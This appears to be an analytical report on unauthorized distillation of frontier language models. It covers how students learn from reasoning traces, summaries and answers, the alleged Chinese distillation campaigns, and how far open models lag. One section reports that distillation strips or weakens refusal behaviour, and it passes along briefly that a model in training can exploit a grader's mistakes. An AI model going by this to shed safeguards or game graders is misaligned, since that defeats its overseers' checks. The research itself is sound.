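Most closed-model providers hide the reasoning trace and return only the answer, so it matters whether a student model needs the trace or can learn from the answer alone. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports the biggest differences between training on the two. The researchers trained three small models on a teacher's full traces, and then again on the final answers alone. They tested the students on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Scores are percentages of problems solved.

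| Student | GSM8K, trained on traces | GSM8K, trained on answers | MATH, trained on traces | MATH, trained on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1 | 4.2 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7 | 5.2 | 15.4 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9 | 6.1 | 44.2 | 10.4 |

These gaps exaggerate what a rival loses when a provider hides the reasoning trace. The final answer to these problems is usually a bare number or expression. A student trained on bare answers learns to reply without any working, and that alone probably lowers its score. But a commercial model normally returns a worked solution or a complete program, which shows some of the reasoning.

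A test with web agents comes closer to the commercial situation, because the teacher's actions stayed in the training data throughout. The students in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) learned to carry out tasks on websites by imitating records of a teacher's actions and reasoning. On the WebArena benchmark, a student trained on the full records completed 41.5% of the tasks, compared with 33.6% for a student trained on the records without the reasoning. The reasoning helped, but the student trained without it still completed about four fifths as many tasks, some of which it may have been able to do before any training.

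Students trained on partial reasoning traces did worse than those trained without any. The teacher's blocks of reasoning averaged about 1,000 characters. Students trained on blocks cut to 500 characters completed 31.0% of tasks, and those trained on blocks cut to 250 completed 26.8%. The researchers think the students learned to break off in the middle of a thought. When the researchers let the teacher think for longer, its visible reasoning got no longer and the student's score dropped to 24.4%. They think the teacher did more of its reasoning out of sight and wrote down a more condensed version. If so, a model that reasons better can be a worse teacher when its output shows less of that reasoning.

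In *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026), students trained only on a teacher's reasoning about how to summarise court opinions, without the summaries, often kept reasoning when asked for a summary. Training on the same reasoning as a response to an ordinary request for a summary avoided this problem. Answers therefore have some value of their own, because they teach a student what to deliver and when to stop, but a developer can supply that lesson fairly easily.

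Summaries are somewhere in between, and the best evidence on them seems at first to conflict. Anthropic fine-tuned base models on real transcripts of Claude's work to see how much they would improve, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is about the company's report. When Anthropic replaced parts of the visible reasoning with summaries, the student models clearly improved less in agentic coding and cybersecurity, but the results in biology were mixed.

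Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, point out that Anthropic measured its students immediately after distillation, whereas a serious rival would keep training them. They trained one small Llama model on an open teacher's full traces and another on approximate traces that a weak model had rebuilt from summaries. The student with the rebuilt traces did worse after distillation. After reinforcement learning, the two students scored essentially the same on the harder mathematics problems, and both did better than a student that had skipped distillation. The results were similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers.

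The two findings are consistent if a summary gives the student the right approach but not the skill to carry it out. A student that knows only to split 17 × 6 into two parts will often get the steps wrong, and reinforcement learning rewards its correct attempts. Javaheri and colleagues tested this only in mathematics and on students with at most 3 billion parameters. It is less certain for long programming tasks, where a summary may leave out hundreds of small decisions.

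The Anthropic tests also give a rough idea of how much material a rival needs. rud.is reports that the company counts a distillation attempt as successful if it yields about 10,000 transcripts or more and a real improvement on tests of coding, cybersecurity or biology. One transcript can contain many exchanges. If each contained fifty, a figure invented for illustration, DeepSeek's alleged total in February would make 3,000 transcripts, below the threshold, while Alibaba's from May to July would be three hundred times the threshold. Uncertainty about the counts therefore matters mainly for the smallest alleged campaigns.

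### Distillation before reinforcement learning

Javaheri and colleagues also compared distillation directly with reinforcement learning. They trained each student on the same set of questions, using either a teacher's solutions or reinforcement learning, and averaged its accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks. Reinforcement learning produced higher accuracy in almost every case, the reverse of what DeepSeek had found. Students trained by distillation and then reinforcement learning did better than those trained by only one of the two.

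These results probably differ from DeepSeek's because the teachers were different. R1 was far stronger than the models DeepSeek trained on its outputs. The main teacher in the later experiments had only 14 billion parameters and had been trained with the same kind of reinforcement learning that could be applied directly to the students, so they had less to gain from its outputs. Javaheri and colleagues note that earlier research is also divided, and that results from some Qwen models don't hold for other model families.

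Their explanation of why the combination works relies on a measure called pass@k, the probability that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model already does some of the time, and distillation increases the number of problems the model can sometimes solve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student model solves a hard problem once in a hundred attempts and gets eight attempts during reinforcement learning. Its chance of producing at least one success to learn from is 1 − 0.99^8, or about 8%. If distillation first raises its success rate to one in ten, that chance becomes 1 − 0.90^8, or about 57%.

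In measurements, distillation improved pass@k more than reinforcement learning did when k was large, while reinforcement learning improved pass@1 (ordinary accuracy) more. The distillation loss partly explains this, because its −log p term grows very large when the student gives almost no probability to something the teacher wrote. Training therefore pushes the student to give some probability to everything the teacher does, including methods it can't yet use reliably. Reinforcement learning then concentrates probability on correct attempts, sometimes at the expense of unusual solutions.

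A student can outperform its teacher on questions with checkable answers if the rival developer training it first discards the teacher's wrong replies. Without this filtering, there is little reason to expect the student to do better, because it learns only to match the teacher. If a teacher answers 17 × 6 correctly 90% of the time, a student trained on all its replies learns to do the same, while a student trained only on the correct ones learns to answer 102 every time.

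Reinforcement learning goes further, because it rewards correct answers whether or not the teacher would have written them. Javaheri and colleagues explain that DeepSeek built R1 this way. It fine-tuned the model on examples, trained it with reinforcement learning, and used the improved model to write better examples, repeating this cycle three times. A rival with access to a frontier model could use that model's outputs as the first examples. By the third round, most of the text would come from the rival's own model, which would no longer be limited by the original teacher's ability. However, none of these experiments shows a student overtaking a frontier teacher across a broad range of tasks.

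Nathan Lambert, who writes about how developers train open models, thinks people outside the field greatly overrate the distillation stage. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he says that developers mainly use a teacher's traces to seed reasoning before reinforcement learning, typically with about a million prompts. They then do more rounds of generating and filtering examples, followed by extensive reinforcement learning, which supplies a growing share of the final performance. He thinks distillation mattered more before developers scaled up reinforcement learning, and that its effect is shrinking.

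Lambert is probably right about the share, although he doesn't measure it. But the first stage can matter even if the share is small. If distillation determines which problems a model can solve at all when reinforcement learning starts, some of the later gains depend on it too. Lambert allows for this when he says that distillation is likely to be very useful for a model entering a new field. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which US companies are far ahead. How much a rival loses if it can't distill depends on what other ways it has to prepare its model for reinforcement learning.

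### Other work a teacher can do

A frontier model can also help a rival produce materials for reinforcement learning, so the student doesn't have to imitate the frontier model's text. Anthropic said in February that the labs it accused wanted either good responses to train on or tens of thousands of distinct tasks for reinforcement learning. Lambert says that finding prompts, which set the tasks, is now often the hardest part of building a training set, especially prompts that come with an environment. An environment is a practice system where an agent can act and a program can check what it did.

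Anthropic's September report describes several such uses. Zhipu allegedly had Claude write tasks, solutions and the tests used to grade them. Xiaomi used Claude to rebuild, from session records, the programming environments in which users of Xiaomi's own models had been working, and to write both sides of invented conversations between a developer and a model. Alibaba used Claude to help build reinforcement learning environments and research model architecture.

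Extracted reasoning traces can contain formatting errors and stray text, which a student model would learn along with the reasoning. Cleaning these traces took up most of Zhipu's traffic to Claude over ten days in June, when Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in a single cleaning step. Zhipu also used Claude to score its training data and filter out the weaker examples.

The first part of the Shanghai researchers' project, summarised in *Scaling of Search and Learning*, suggests that a stronger model is a better grader. The researchers compared two ways of scoring the individual steps of a mathematical solution, and o1-mini's marks were better than those from an existing method called Math-Shepherd. Lambert doubts that grading by a stronger model improves Chinese flagship models much. He argues that grades are noisy and that a model as expensive as Fable would cost too much to use as a grader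 throughout a large training run. He also suggests that the requests for grades that Anthropic reported were few enough to have been for a small experiment or for starting off an in-house grader.

One of the Zhipu cases combines several of these jobs. Before the company released GLM 5.3, its researchers allegedly turned public records of software vulnerabilities into practice hacking challenges, had another US developer's top model demonstrate how to solve them, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions.

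Demonstrations matter most for long agent tasks, which many of the alleged campaigns targeted. The record of such a task contains what the agent saw, what it wrote to itself and what it did, in order. The student trains to predict the teacher's next piece of text from everything before it, as with a reasoning trace. Small errors add up over a long job. A student that chooses a workable action 98% of the time, and can't recover from a bad one, would finish a fifty-step job only about 36% of the time (0.98^50). The teacher's records contain good decisions, but few examples of the situations that the student's own mistakes create. The student has to practise in an environment of its own to learn to recover from them.

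### Limits on what a student learns

A student's base model strongly affects how much it learns from the same kind of training data. The comparison of traces and answers found that, after training on full traces, the Qwen student solved almost three times as many MATH problems as a Llama student twice its size. The smallest Llama model gained almost nothing on MATH from training on traces instead of answers. Qwen presumably had some of its advantage before distillation. Even so, the 2023 finding that imitation can't replace a good base model has held up better than the finding about reasoning from the same year. It also implies that developers with strong pretraining have the most to gain from a leak, and small firms without it have the least.

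The most capable model isn't always the best teacher. Lambert says that OpenThoughts and Olmo, two leading open projects that train reasoning models on teachers' traces, have found it very hard to improve their results by switching to the most capable models. A smaller, less obvious model often taught better. He concludes that Chinese developers may not need the newest Claude or GPT model, and that open-weight models may be easier to learn from. If he is right, the most alarming accusations, which concern the newest and most capable models, may involve the outputs that improve a student model least.

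Researchers are now trying to match training data to the student model. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) compares training on answers with training on several kinds of reasoning trace. The student writes some of the traces itself, and the researchers keep only those that reach the known correct answer. They select others from a teacher's attempts, using a score that the student assigns. For a third kind, the teacher rewrites the student's draft. The first method requires questions with known answers but no stronger model.

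Test scores can also miss what a student has failed to learn. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026), a position paper, argues that researchers too readily assume that a student which matches its teacher on the main benchmark has kept the teacher's other abilities. It calls distillation a "lossy projection" of the teacher's behaviour. In a small example of such loss, Javaheri and colleagues found that students trained on traces rebuilt from summaries sometimes got worse at easy school problems, even as they caught up on the hard ones. A near-tie between a Chinese and an American model on public benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that distillation has copied everything that makes the American model useful.

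Students can also pick up a teacher's mistakes. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the teacher's wrong behaviour passed disproportionately to the student, and that this effect grew as training relied more heavily on the teacher. In many cases, random controls improved accuracy at least as much as distillation did. The study was about neural networks in general, and its results are hard to reconcile with the large gains from reasoning traces, so they shouldn't be taken to show that those gains are illusory. They do give developers a reason to check a teacher's answers before training on them.

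### Whether safeguards carry over

Anthropic claims that a student model can become more capable in dangerous areas such as biology and cybersecurity, even if the exchanges it learned from contain little about them. It also claims that the student doesn't inherit Claude's safeguards. In a February post, Anthropic called it unlikely that distilled models would keep the safeguards, and by September it said without qualification that they don't. Its September report gives no method or figures for either claim.

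*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) partly supports the first claim. Open models trained only on harmless answers from a neighbouring field narrowed the gap with a stronger closed model on dangerous tasks by about 40%. Answers from more distant areas of science and engineering helped much less, so the results fall well short of supporting Anthropic's suggestion that general reasoning is enough. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, so this isn't a fully independent check. The paper also doesn't test the second claim, because the student models were versions that no longer refused harmful requests even before the training began.

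The second claim is partly true because some of a provider's safeguards are classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and replies, and a rival does not copy these by training on the model's replies. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, have identical weights, according to rud.is, and differ in that Fable has broader classifiers. Anthropic also trains the model itself to decline some requests, and a student could in principle learn this from examples. But a rival that collects coding sessions and mathematical reasoning will see few refusals and has good reason to delete the ones it finds.

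Distillation can weaken a student model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, even when the training data is harmless. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), an independent study, tested three models before and after distillation on harmless instruction-following data. On most of the safety benchmarks, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded more often against all three models after distillation. In the worst example the paper highlights, the success rate against a student from Google's Gemma family rose by about 35 percentage points on a benchmark called SORRY-Bench. The size of the increase depended on whether the training examples used the model's normal chat format.

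This supports Anthropic's general point and goes slightly further, because these students lost some of the caution they already had. It doesn't show that distilled models have to be unsafe, because the researchers stopped after distillation. A company releasing a product can train refusals back in and put its own classifiers around the model.

A student can also acquire bad behavior from a teacher without being trained on examples of it. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) warns that when someone has deliberately weakened a teacher's safety training, its students may inherit the weakness even from data with no overtly harmful content. The paper used 100 harmful requests to measure this. Because it studies compromised teachers, it is not evidence about students of Claude. It matters more for a later developer who distils from a model that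 has already lost its safeguards.

A distilled model's safeguards therefore depend mostly on what its developer chooses to add. The developer may use the teacher's outputs to build them, as DeepSeek allegedly did when it collected Claude's inoffensive answers to political questions.

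## What rivals can learn without any leak

Distillation can make a student model more capable, but it saves a rival time only if the rival had no other way to reach the same capability as quickly. Sceptics point to several public alternatives.

People often mix three different claims about leakage. Some say that public material already gives rivals everything they could get by querying Claude or GPT. Others say that leakage adds only a little. Still others say that leakage may matter a great deal, which the first group denies, but that nobody can prevent it. The investor Umesh Padval mixed these claims in a January 2025 Reuters story carried by Asia Financial. He said distillation was impossible to stop because anyone could download open models such as Llama, and because Chinese developers could also reach OpenAI's model through its customers. But those developers would have had little reason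 to go through OpenAI's customers if Llama had worked as well for distillation as OpenAI's model.

### Human text and code

Every developer can collect web pages, books and public code, and most of a model's knowledge comes from them. DeepSeek trained V3-Base, the pretrained model it used to build R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens that it says came only from web pages and e-books. Before any post-training, V3-Base solved 15.6% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam on which OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 12%. The two companies may have run the exam differently, but DeepSeek clearly had a strong base model.

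Human writing usually leaves out the reasoning behind the result. Textbooks print the successful proof, and code repositories hold the accepted version. *DeepSeek-R1* says that the answers people write for fine-tuning often omit the reflection and checking that a model needs to learn. The web does contain some of this material, though. DeepSeek says the mathematics and code in its pretraining data included a lot of step-by-step reasoning, which enabled the model to produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from.

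### AI-written text on the web

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about 24% of public web pages in August 2026 contained text that an AI model had written or edited. Visokay, Pan and colleagues ran two automatic detectors on 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They corrected for the detectors' errors using labelled texts and pages from before 2022, when AI-written text was rare. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Counting back at those rates gives a share of about 11% in January 2025, just after DeepSeek released V3.

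Most of this text is probably poor training material for a frontier model. Almost four fifths of the growth came from the least connected sites, which belong mainly to small businesses, local organisations and private individuals. A small business's home page won't teach a model much about technical skills such as debugging. On the least connected sites of all, 27.5% of pages contained AI text, compared with 11.6% on the most connected, and the share was also lower on government and university sites. The estimate also includes pages that a model only edited, and it doesn't identify the model.

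Collections of chats that users voluntarily shared are more useful, because they keep each question with its reply. Training on the Open-o1 project's published responses improved the reasoning of two small models, so a public collection can transfer more than style. But developers who rely on one are limited to the questions other people chose to ask.

DeepSeek has said that some web pages in the training data for its V3-Base model contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", and that the model may therefore have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly. The disclosure is in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version of the R1 paper that Nature published. DeepSeek also said it had not deliberately added OpenAI-generated data in the closing phase of pretraining.

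The admission is convenient for DeepSeek, since it offers an innocent explanation for any resemblance between its models and ChatGPT. It is also hard to check. DeepSeek put no figure on "significant", and Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gave the company a score of zero for disclosing how it acquired its data. The report also noted that DeepSeek had not fully explained the source of the data used to turn V3 into R1. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* also called the disclosure opaque.

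Even if the statement is entirely true, it barely supports the claim that leakage adds nothing. OpenAI's capabilities would still have reached a competitor through the outputs of OpenAI's models, which this report counts as leakage. The only difference is that nobody needed a false account, so OpenAI had no account to close. AI-written web pages are therefore better evidence that some leakage can't be prevented than that rivals don't benefit from it.

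### Learning to reason without a teacher

R1-Zero is much better evidence that a developer can do without a teacher. DeepSeek built it while developing R1 by training V3-Base with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, without first fine-tuning it on examples of reasoning.

DeepSeek prompted the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer, and had it attempt each question 16 times. A program rewarded the model for right answers and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required places. DeepSeek didn't use another model to grade these tasks, because a model in training can learn to exploit its grader's mistakes.

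DeepSeek's method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, then compared each attempt with the other attempts at the same question:

advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and every attempt follows the format. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, within limits on how much the model can change at each step. If all 16 attempts fail, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing about how to answer the question.

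The base model therefore has to succeed sometimes. If V3-Base solved every question 15.6% of the time, which is its AIME score, at least one of 16 attempts would succeed on about 93% of questions (1 − 0.844^16). Real questions vary in difficulty, so the true share would be lower, but the model could still learn from most of them.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, slightly above the 74% that OpenAI had reported for o1. The score was 86.7% when DeepSeek sampled several answers to each problem and took the most common one. The model's reasoning traces grew longer during training, and it increasingly rechecked its steps and tried alternatives, although DeepSeek hadn't trained it on demonstrations of either.

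The table compares R1-Zero with the finished R1, which DeepSeek also fine-tuned on examples that included ordinary writing and question answering. Every row except the last shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Test | What it covers | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | Self-contained coding problems | 50.0 | 65.9 |
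| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 43.2 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 12.2 | 53.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | How often a judge prefers the reply, in % | 24.7 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero had little or nothing to gain from the later training stages in mathematics and science, but it was far behind R1 in editing code and in writing replies that people would want to read. Guo and colleagues attribute part of the improvement on those two tests to the non-reasoning and software-engineering examples they added. A stronger model could have supplied such examples. They concede that R1 was not much better than V3 at software engineering, because checking each attempt took so long that they had done little large-scale reinforcement learning on it. For tasks with no reliable check, such as writing, they used examples annotated by people and only brief reinforcement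 learning.

The main objection to R1-Zero as evidence is that its base model, V3-Base, may owe some of its ability to OpenAI outputs in its web training data. The computer scientist Kambhampati explained to Science News, in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, that reinforcement learning of this kind promotes a right answer that is already among the model's likely guesses. OpenAI's outputs could have made some of those guesses better at the start, but they probably don't explain much of the rise to 77.9%. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, only three months after o1-preview, and OpenAI hid o1's raw traces. The OpenAI outputs on the web by then were mostly ordinary ChatGPT answers, and GPT-4o itself scored only 12% on the exam.

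DeepSeek could also have trained on OpenAI's outputs deliberately and not said so. DeepSeek told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Nobody outside the company can verify that. The case for R1-Zero depends less on trust because DeepSeek published the recipe, which calls for no such examples, and others can try it on a different base model. Many have apparently built on it, and Scientific American quotes the view that almost all reinforcement learning work on language models in 2025 might have been inspired by R1 in some way.

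The claim that rivals don't need leakage is nearly right for mathematics and similar problems. They need hard questions, a reliable way to check answers, a good base model and enough computing power.

### Open-weight models as teachers

Rivals can also learn from models that developers give away. Anyone who downloads R1 can run as many prompts through it as they can afford and save the full traces, without needing an account that a provider could ban. Distilling such a model is lawful if its licence allows it, though some licences set conditions. Meta's Llama licence, for instance, required anyone using the model for distillation to disclose it, Asia Financial reported.

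American developers use Chinese models in this way. Thinking Machines Lab, the US company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company used data generated by open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training. The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines' first AI model 'Inkling'* placed this in pretraining, apparently by mistake, since the same sentence calls the material early post-training data. According to the machine-learning writer Raschka, post-training began with fine-tuning on text from open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5. Reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts, then used most of the post-training computing power. Inkling's architecture also drew on DeepSeek-V3, according to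 董's *前OpenAI CTO的首款AI大模型*, a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report.

Thinking Machines Lab's model Inkling supports the claim that leakage from closed models adds little. The company, which has about 200 employees, pretrained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens, used open models to get reinforcement learning started and did the rest itself. But the result was not a frontier model, and the company said in *Inkling* (2026) that the model was not the strongest available, "open or closed".

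Cursor, an American maker of coding software, followed Kimi K2.5's example and also built its Composer 2 model from Kimi's weights. Moonshot called this an authorised commercial partnership in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). Cursor says that about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into its own training, according to VentureBeat. Starting from Kimi's weights saves even more work than distillation, which would have meant training on Kimi's outputs. Ordinary businesses are also trying open models. Fortune (2026) reported that the share of AI-buying firms paying for platforms that serve open-weight and Chinese-developed models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July, based on spending data from customers of the finance company Ramp.

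Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, concludes that the borrowing goes both ways. This counters the view that distillation is peculiar to Chinese developers, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that leakage helps rivals catch up, because the American borrowers in these cases were also behind the leading labs. Cursor built on Kimi's weights and Thinking Machines trained on Kimi's outputs, presumably to save time and money, and the accused Chinese developers may have used Claude for the same reason. The cases differ in consent, since Moonshot chose to publish Kimi's weights.

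Open-weight models are also an imperfect substitute for closed ones because the developers accused of distilling Claude are among those that make the best open models. Fortune (2026) quotes Mozilla's Krikorian as saying that "the open frontier is becoming increasingly Chinese-built". A newcomer such as Thinking Machines can learn a lot from Kimi, but Moonshot can't get ahead of Kimi by downloading it. Moonshot could still learn from another company's open model that is better at a particular skill. The teacher doesn't have to be the strongest model available, since open projects have often got better results from weaker ones. But closed models are the obvious place for a developer already at the open frontier to look for skills that no open model has yet.

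Open models may also pass on leaked capabilities. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot collected millions of exchanges with Claude. If any of them went into Kimi K2.5, Inkling learned a little from Claude indirectly, without any wrongdoing by Thinking Machines. Once a leak has reached an open model, other developers don't need to repeat it, so the success of open-weight teachers doesn't show that the field would have moved as fast without leaks.

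### What public sources leave out

Public AI text is older than what a rival can request from a model today. People have to use a model and publish the results before anyone can collect them, and by then the provider may have released a better model. Nobody has sorted the text by difficulty or marked which answers are right, and most of it has no reasoning trace. A developer can filter it, but only for answers to questions people have already asked.

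Records of long agent tasks are probably the scarcest material. When an AI agent spends three hours fixing a program, the finished code may eventually appear on the web, but the agent's commands, failed tests and abandoned approaches stay in logs held by the user or the provider. Some of those logs are for sale. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* describes developers buying records of conversations that other people had with American models through legitimate accounts. Developers probably wouldn't pay for these records if free ones of the same quality were easy to find.

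It is tempting to go further and argue that, because Chinese developers pay for targeted access and risk punishment to get it, the access must be very valuable to them. That doesn't follow. A company will buy data when

value of the data > price + (chance of a penalty × cost of the penalty).

Alibaba's decision to buy the data shows only that the data was worth more to it than the cost, which may be small. If each of the 151 million exchanges Anthropic attributes to Alibaba cost five cents, and Alibaba spends $1 billion a year on building models, the data would cost about $7.5 million, less than three days' spending. The price and the annual budget are invented for illustration, but under them, buying would make sense even if it brought the next model forward by only three days. The expected penalty was probably modest too, because up to September the usual consequence was losing the accounts,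 and proposed sanctions had not been adopted.

We can learn more from what the developers asked for than from what they spent. Anthropic reports that the largest campaigns sought reasoning traces, software engineering and long tasks, which public sources lack. They didn't spend most of their effort on school mathematics or general knowledge. This is consistent with developers already having the public material and wanting what it lacked. It doesn't show how much they gained, because a developer will fill even a small gap if doing so is cheap.

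### Two ways to build a coding agent

A developer with a good base model can use public code to train an agent that finds and fixes bugs in large programs. A repository's history contains the program before and after each repair, and often a test that fails on the old version and passes on the new one. The developer can turn these into practice tasks with automatic checks. It can have an open-weight model attempt the tasks, keep the attempts that pass and fine-tune its own model on them. It can then train its model further with published reinforcement learning methods, rewarding the model's own attempts that pass.

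This approach slows down on tasks that neither the open teacher nor the developer's own model can solve. A stronger closed model's solutions would give reinforcement learning more successes to reward. Suppose fine-tuning on those solutions raises the developer's model from one success in a hundred attempts to one in ten, and the model then gets 16 attempts per task. Without the stronger model, the developer would need about 168 attempts per task to have the same chance of a success. If its model succeeded only once in a thousand attempts, it would need almost 1,700.

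On tasks with an automatic check, leaked outputs partly substitute for computing power. The saving matters little for a mathematics problem that a program can mark instantly, but it matters more when each attempt takes hours and needs its own copy of a large program to run in, which held DeepSeek back in software engineering. It also matters more to a company that export controls have left short of chips. The exact figures depend on the invented success rates, which probably overstate the benefit of leaked outputs, because a developer without them can also start with easier tasks and return to the hard ones once its model has improved.

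Targeted queries would help with judgement as well. A bug fix can pass every test and still be badly written or break something that nobody tested. The developer could ask the stronger model to compare two passing fixes, or to explain where the developer's agent went wrong. Public code reviews contain some of this judgement, but they don't cover the agent's mistakes. The developer could instead build its own grader, but the grader's quality would depend on how well the developer's model already understands code.

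A recent American model, Inkling 2 Small, suggests how far a developer can get on its own. The Indian Express reported that, after releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines said it would post-train its next model only on data it had produced itself. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (Thinking Machines Lab, 5 November 2026) describes reinforcement learning on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. On many of them, an AI grader also judged the model's approach. Inkling 2 Small's scores are close to those of Kimi K3, which US agencies say Moonshot trained partly on Claude's outputs.

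| Test | Inkling 2 Small | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode v2.0 | 25.4% | 17.3% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 72.1% | 68.5% |
| SWEBench Pro v2 (Hard) | 86.3% | 88.2% |
| Vibe Code Bench v1.1 | 81.6% | 85.0% |
| PostTrainBench v1.2 | 31.9% | 31.5% |
| Terminal Bench Science v0.1 | 5.7% | 8.1% |

If what Thinking Machines said about its data is true, it roughly matched Kimi K3 in coding without using a closed model as a teacher. That would be good evidence for the sceptics, with some reservations. Thinking Machines chose the tests and reported the scores itself. It also had a close partnership with Nvidia and didn't face the chip shortage that Chinese developers do. Its model came out at least two months after Kimi K3, and leakage might save a developer a few months. On a separate test in which models had ten hours to speed up low-level code, Inkling 2 Small solved an average of 54.25 of the 69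 tasks, close to Kimi K3's 55.75 but behind GPT-6 Astra's 63.

Public sources are a fairly good substitute for leaked material on mathematics and other short problems that a program can check, but a poor one on long agent tasks. Some of the public material is itself leaked. Providers can't prevent all leakage, because they can't recall text that is already on the web or control every log a customer sells. Whether leakage can be prevented has no bearing on whether rivals benefit from it. Providers can still hinder large, targeted collection by making the access it depends on slower or more expensive.

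The more modest claim, that leakage helps but not much, is the best supported. A capable developer with enough chips seems able to reach most of the same skills by itself, so leakage is more likely to affect when it gets there than whether it does. Leakage probably saves developers the most time when they are training models for long software tasks and when they are short of computing power. Both are true of the accused Chinese companies, so "not much" is less certain for them than for a company like Thinking Machines.

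## How large the gap is, and how much of it leakage explains

If leakage mainly affects when a rival reaches a capability, its effect should appear in the lag. Estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese or open-weight models between four and ten months behind the leaders, depending on the tests and the models compared. The lag without leakage is much harder to estimate, because nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have progressed over the past few years without access to Claude and GPT.

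### Measurements of the lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January. In October 2025 it had estimated the gap at three months and about 7 points.

These figures are less precise than they look. Epoch likened the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI released those models more than eight months apart. Leading models improve in jumps, so the same gap in points can correspond to different numbers of months. Individual scores are uncertain too. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5 had passed the bottom of that range eight months earlier, while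 the top is about equal to the score of GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released three days after Kimi K2.6.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, compares Chinese models with American ones. In November 2025 CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model so far, but still behind the American leaders. In May 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. It used a method from educational testing, which gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

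p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

CAISI then rescales ability so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, a 460-point difference that multiplies the odds by about 12.5. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures only hacking skills. It covers two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. In longer simulated attacks on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September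 2025. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't adapt its setup to them.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, published *Minding the Gap* in October 2026. The web version, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, compares the leading American and Chinese models on Epoch's index. SCSP estimated by eye from a chart that the gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and rose to about 9 by November 2025. It also cites later scores of 163 for Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3, a gap of 5 points.

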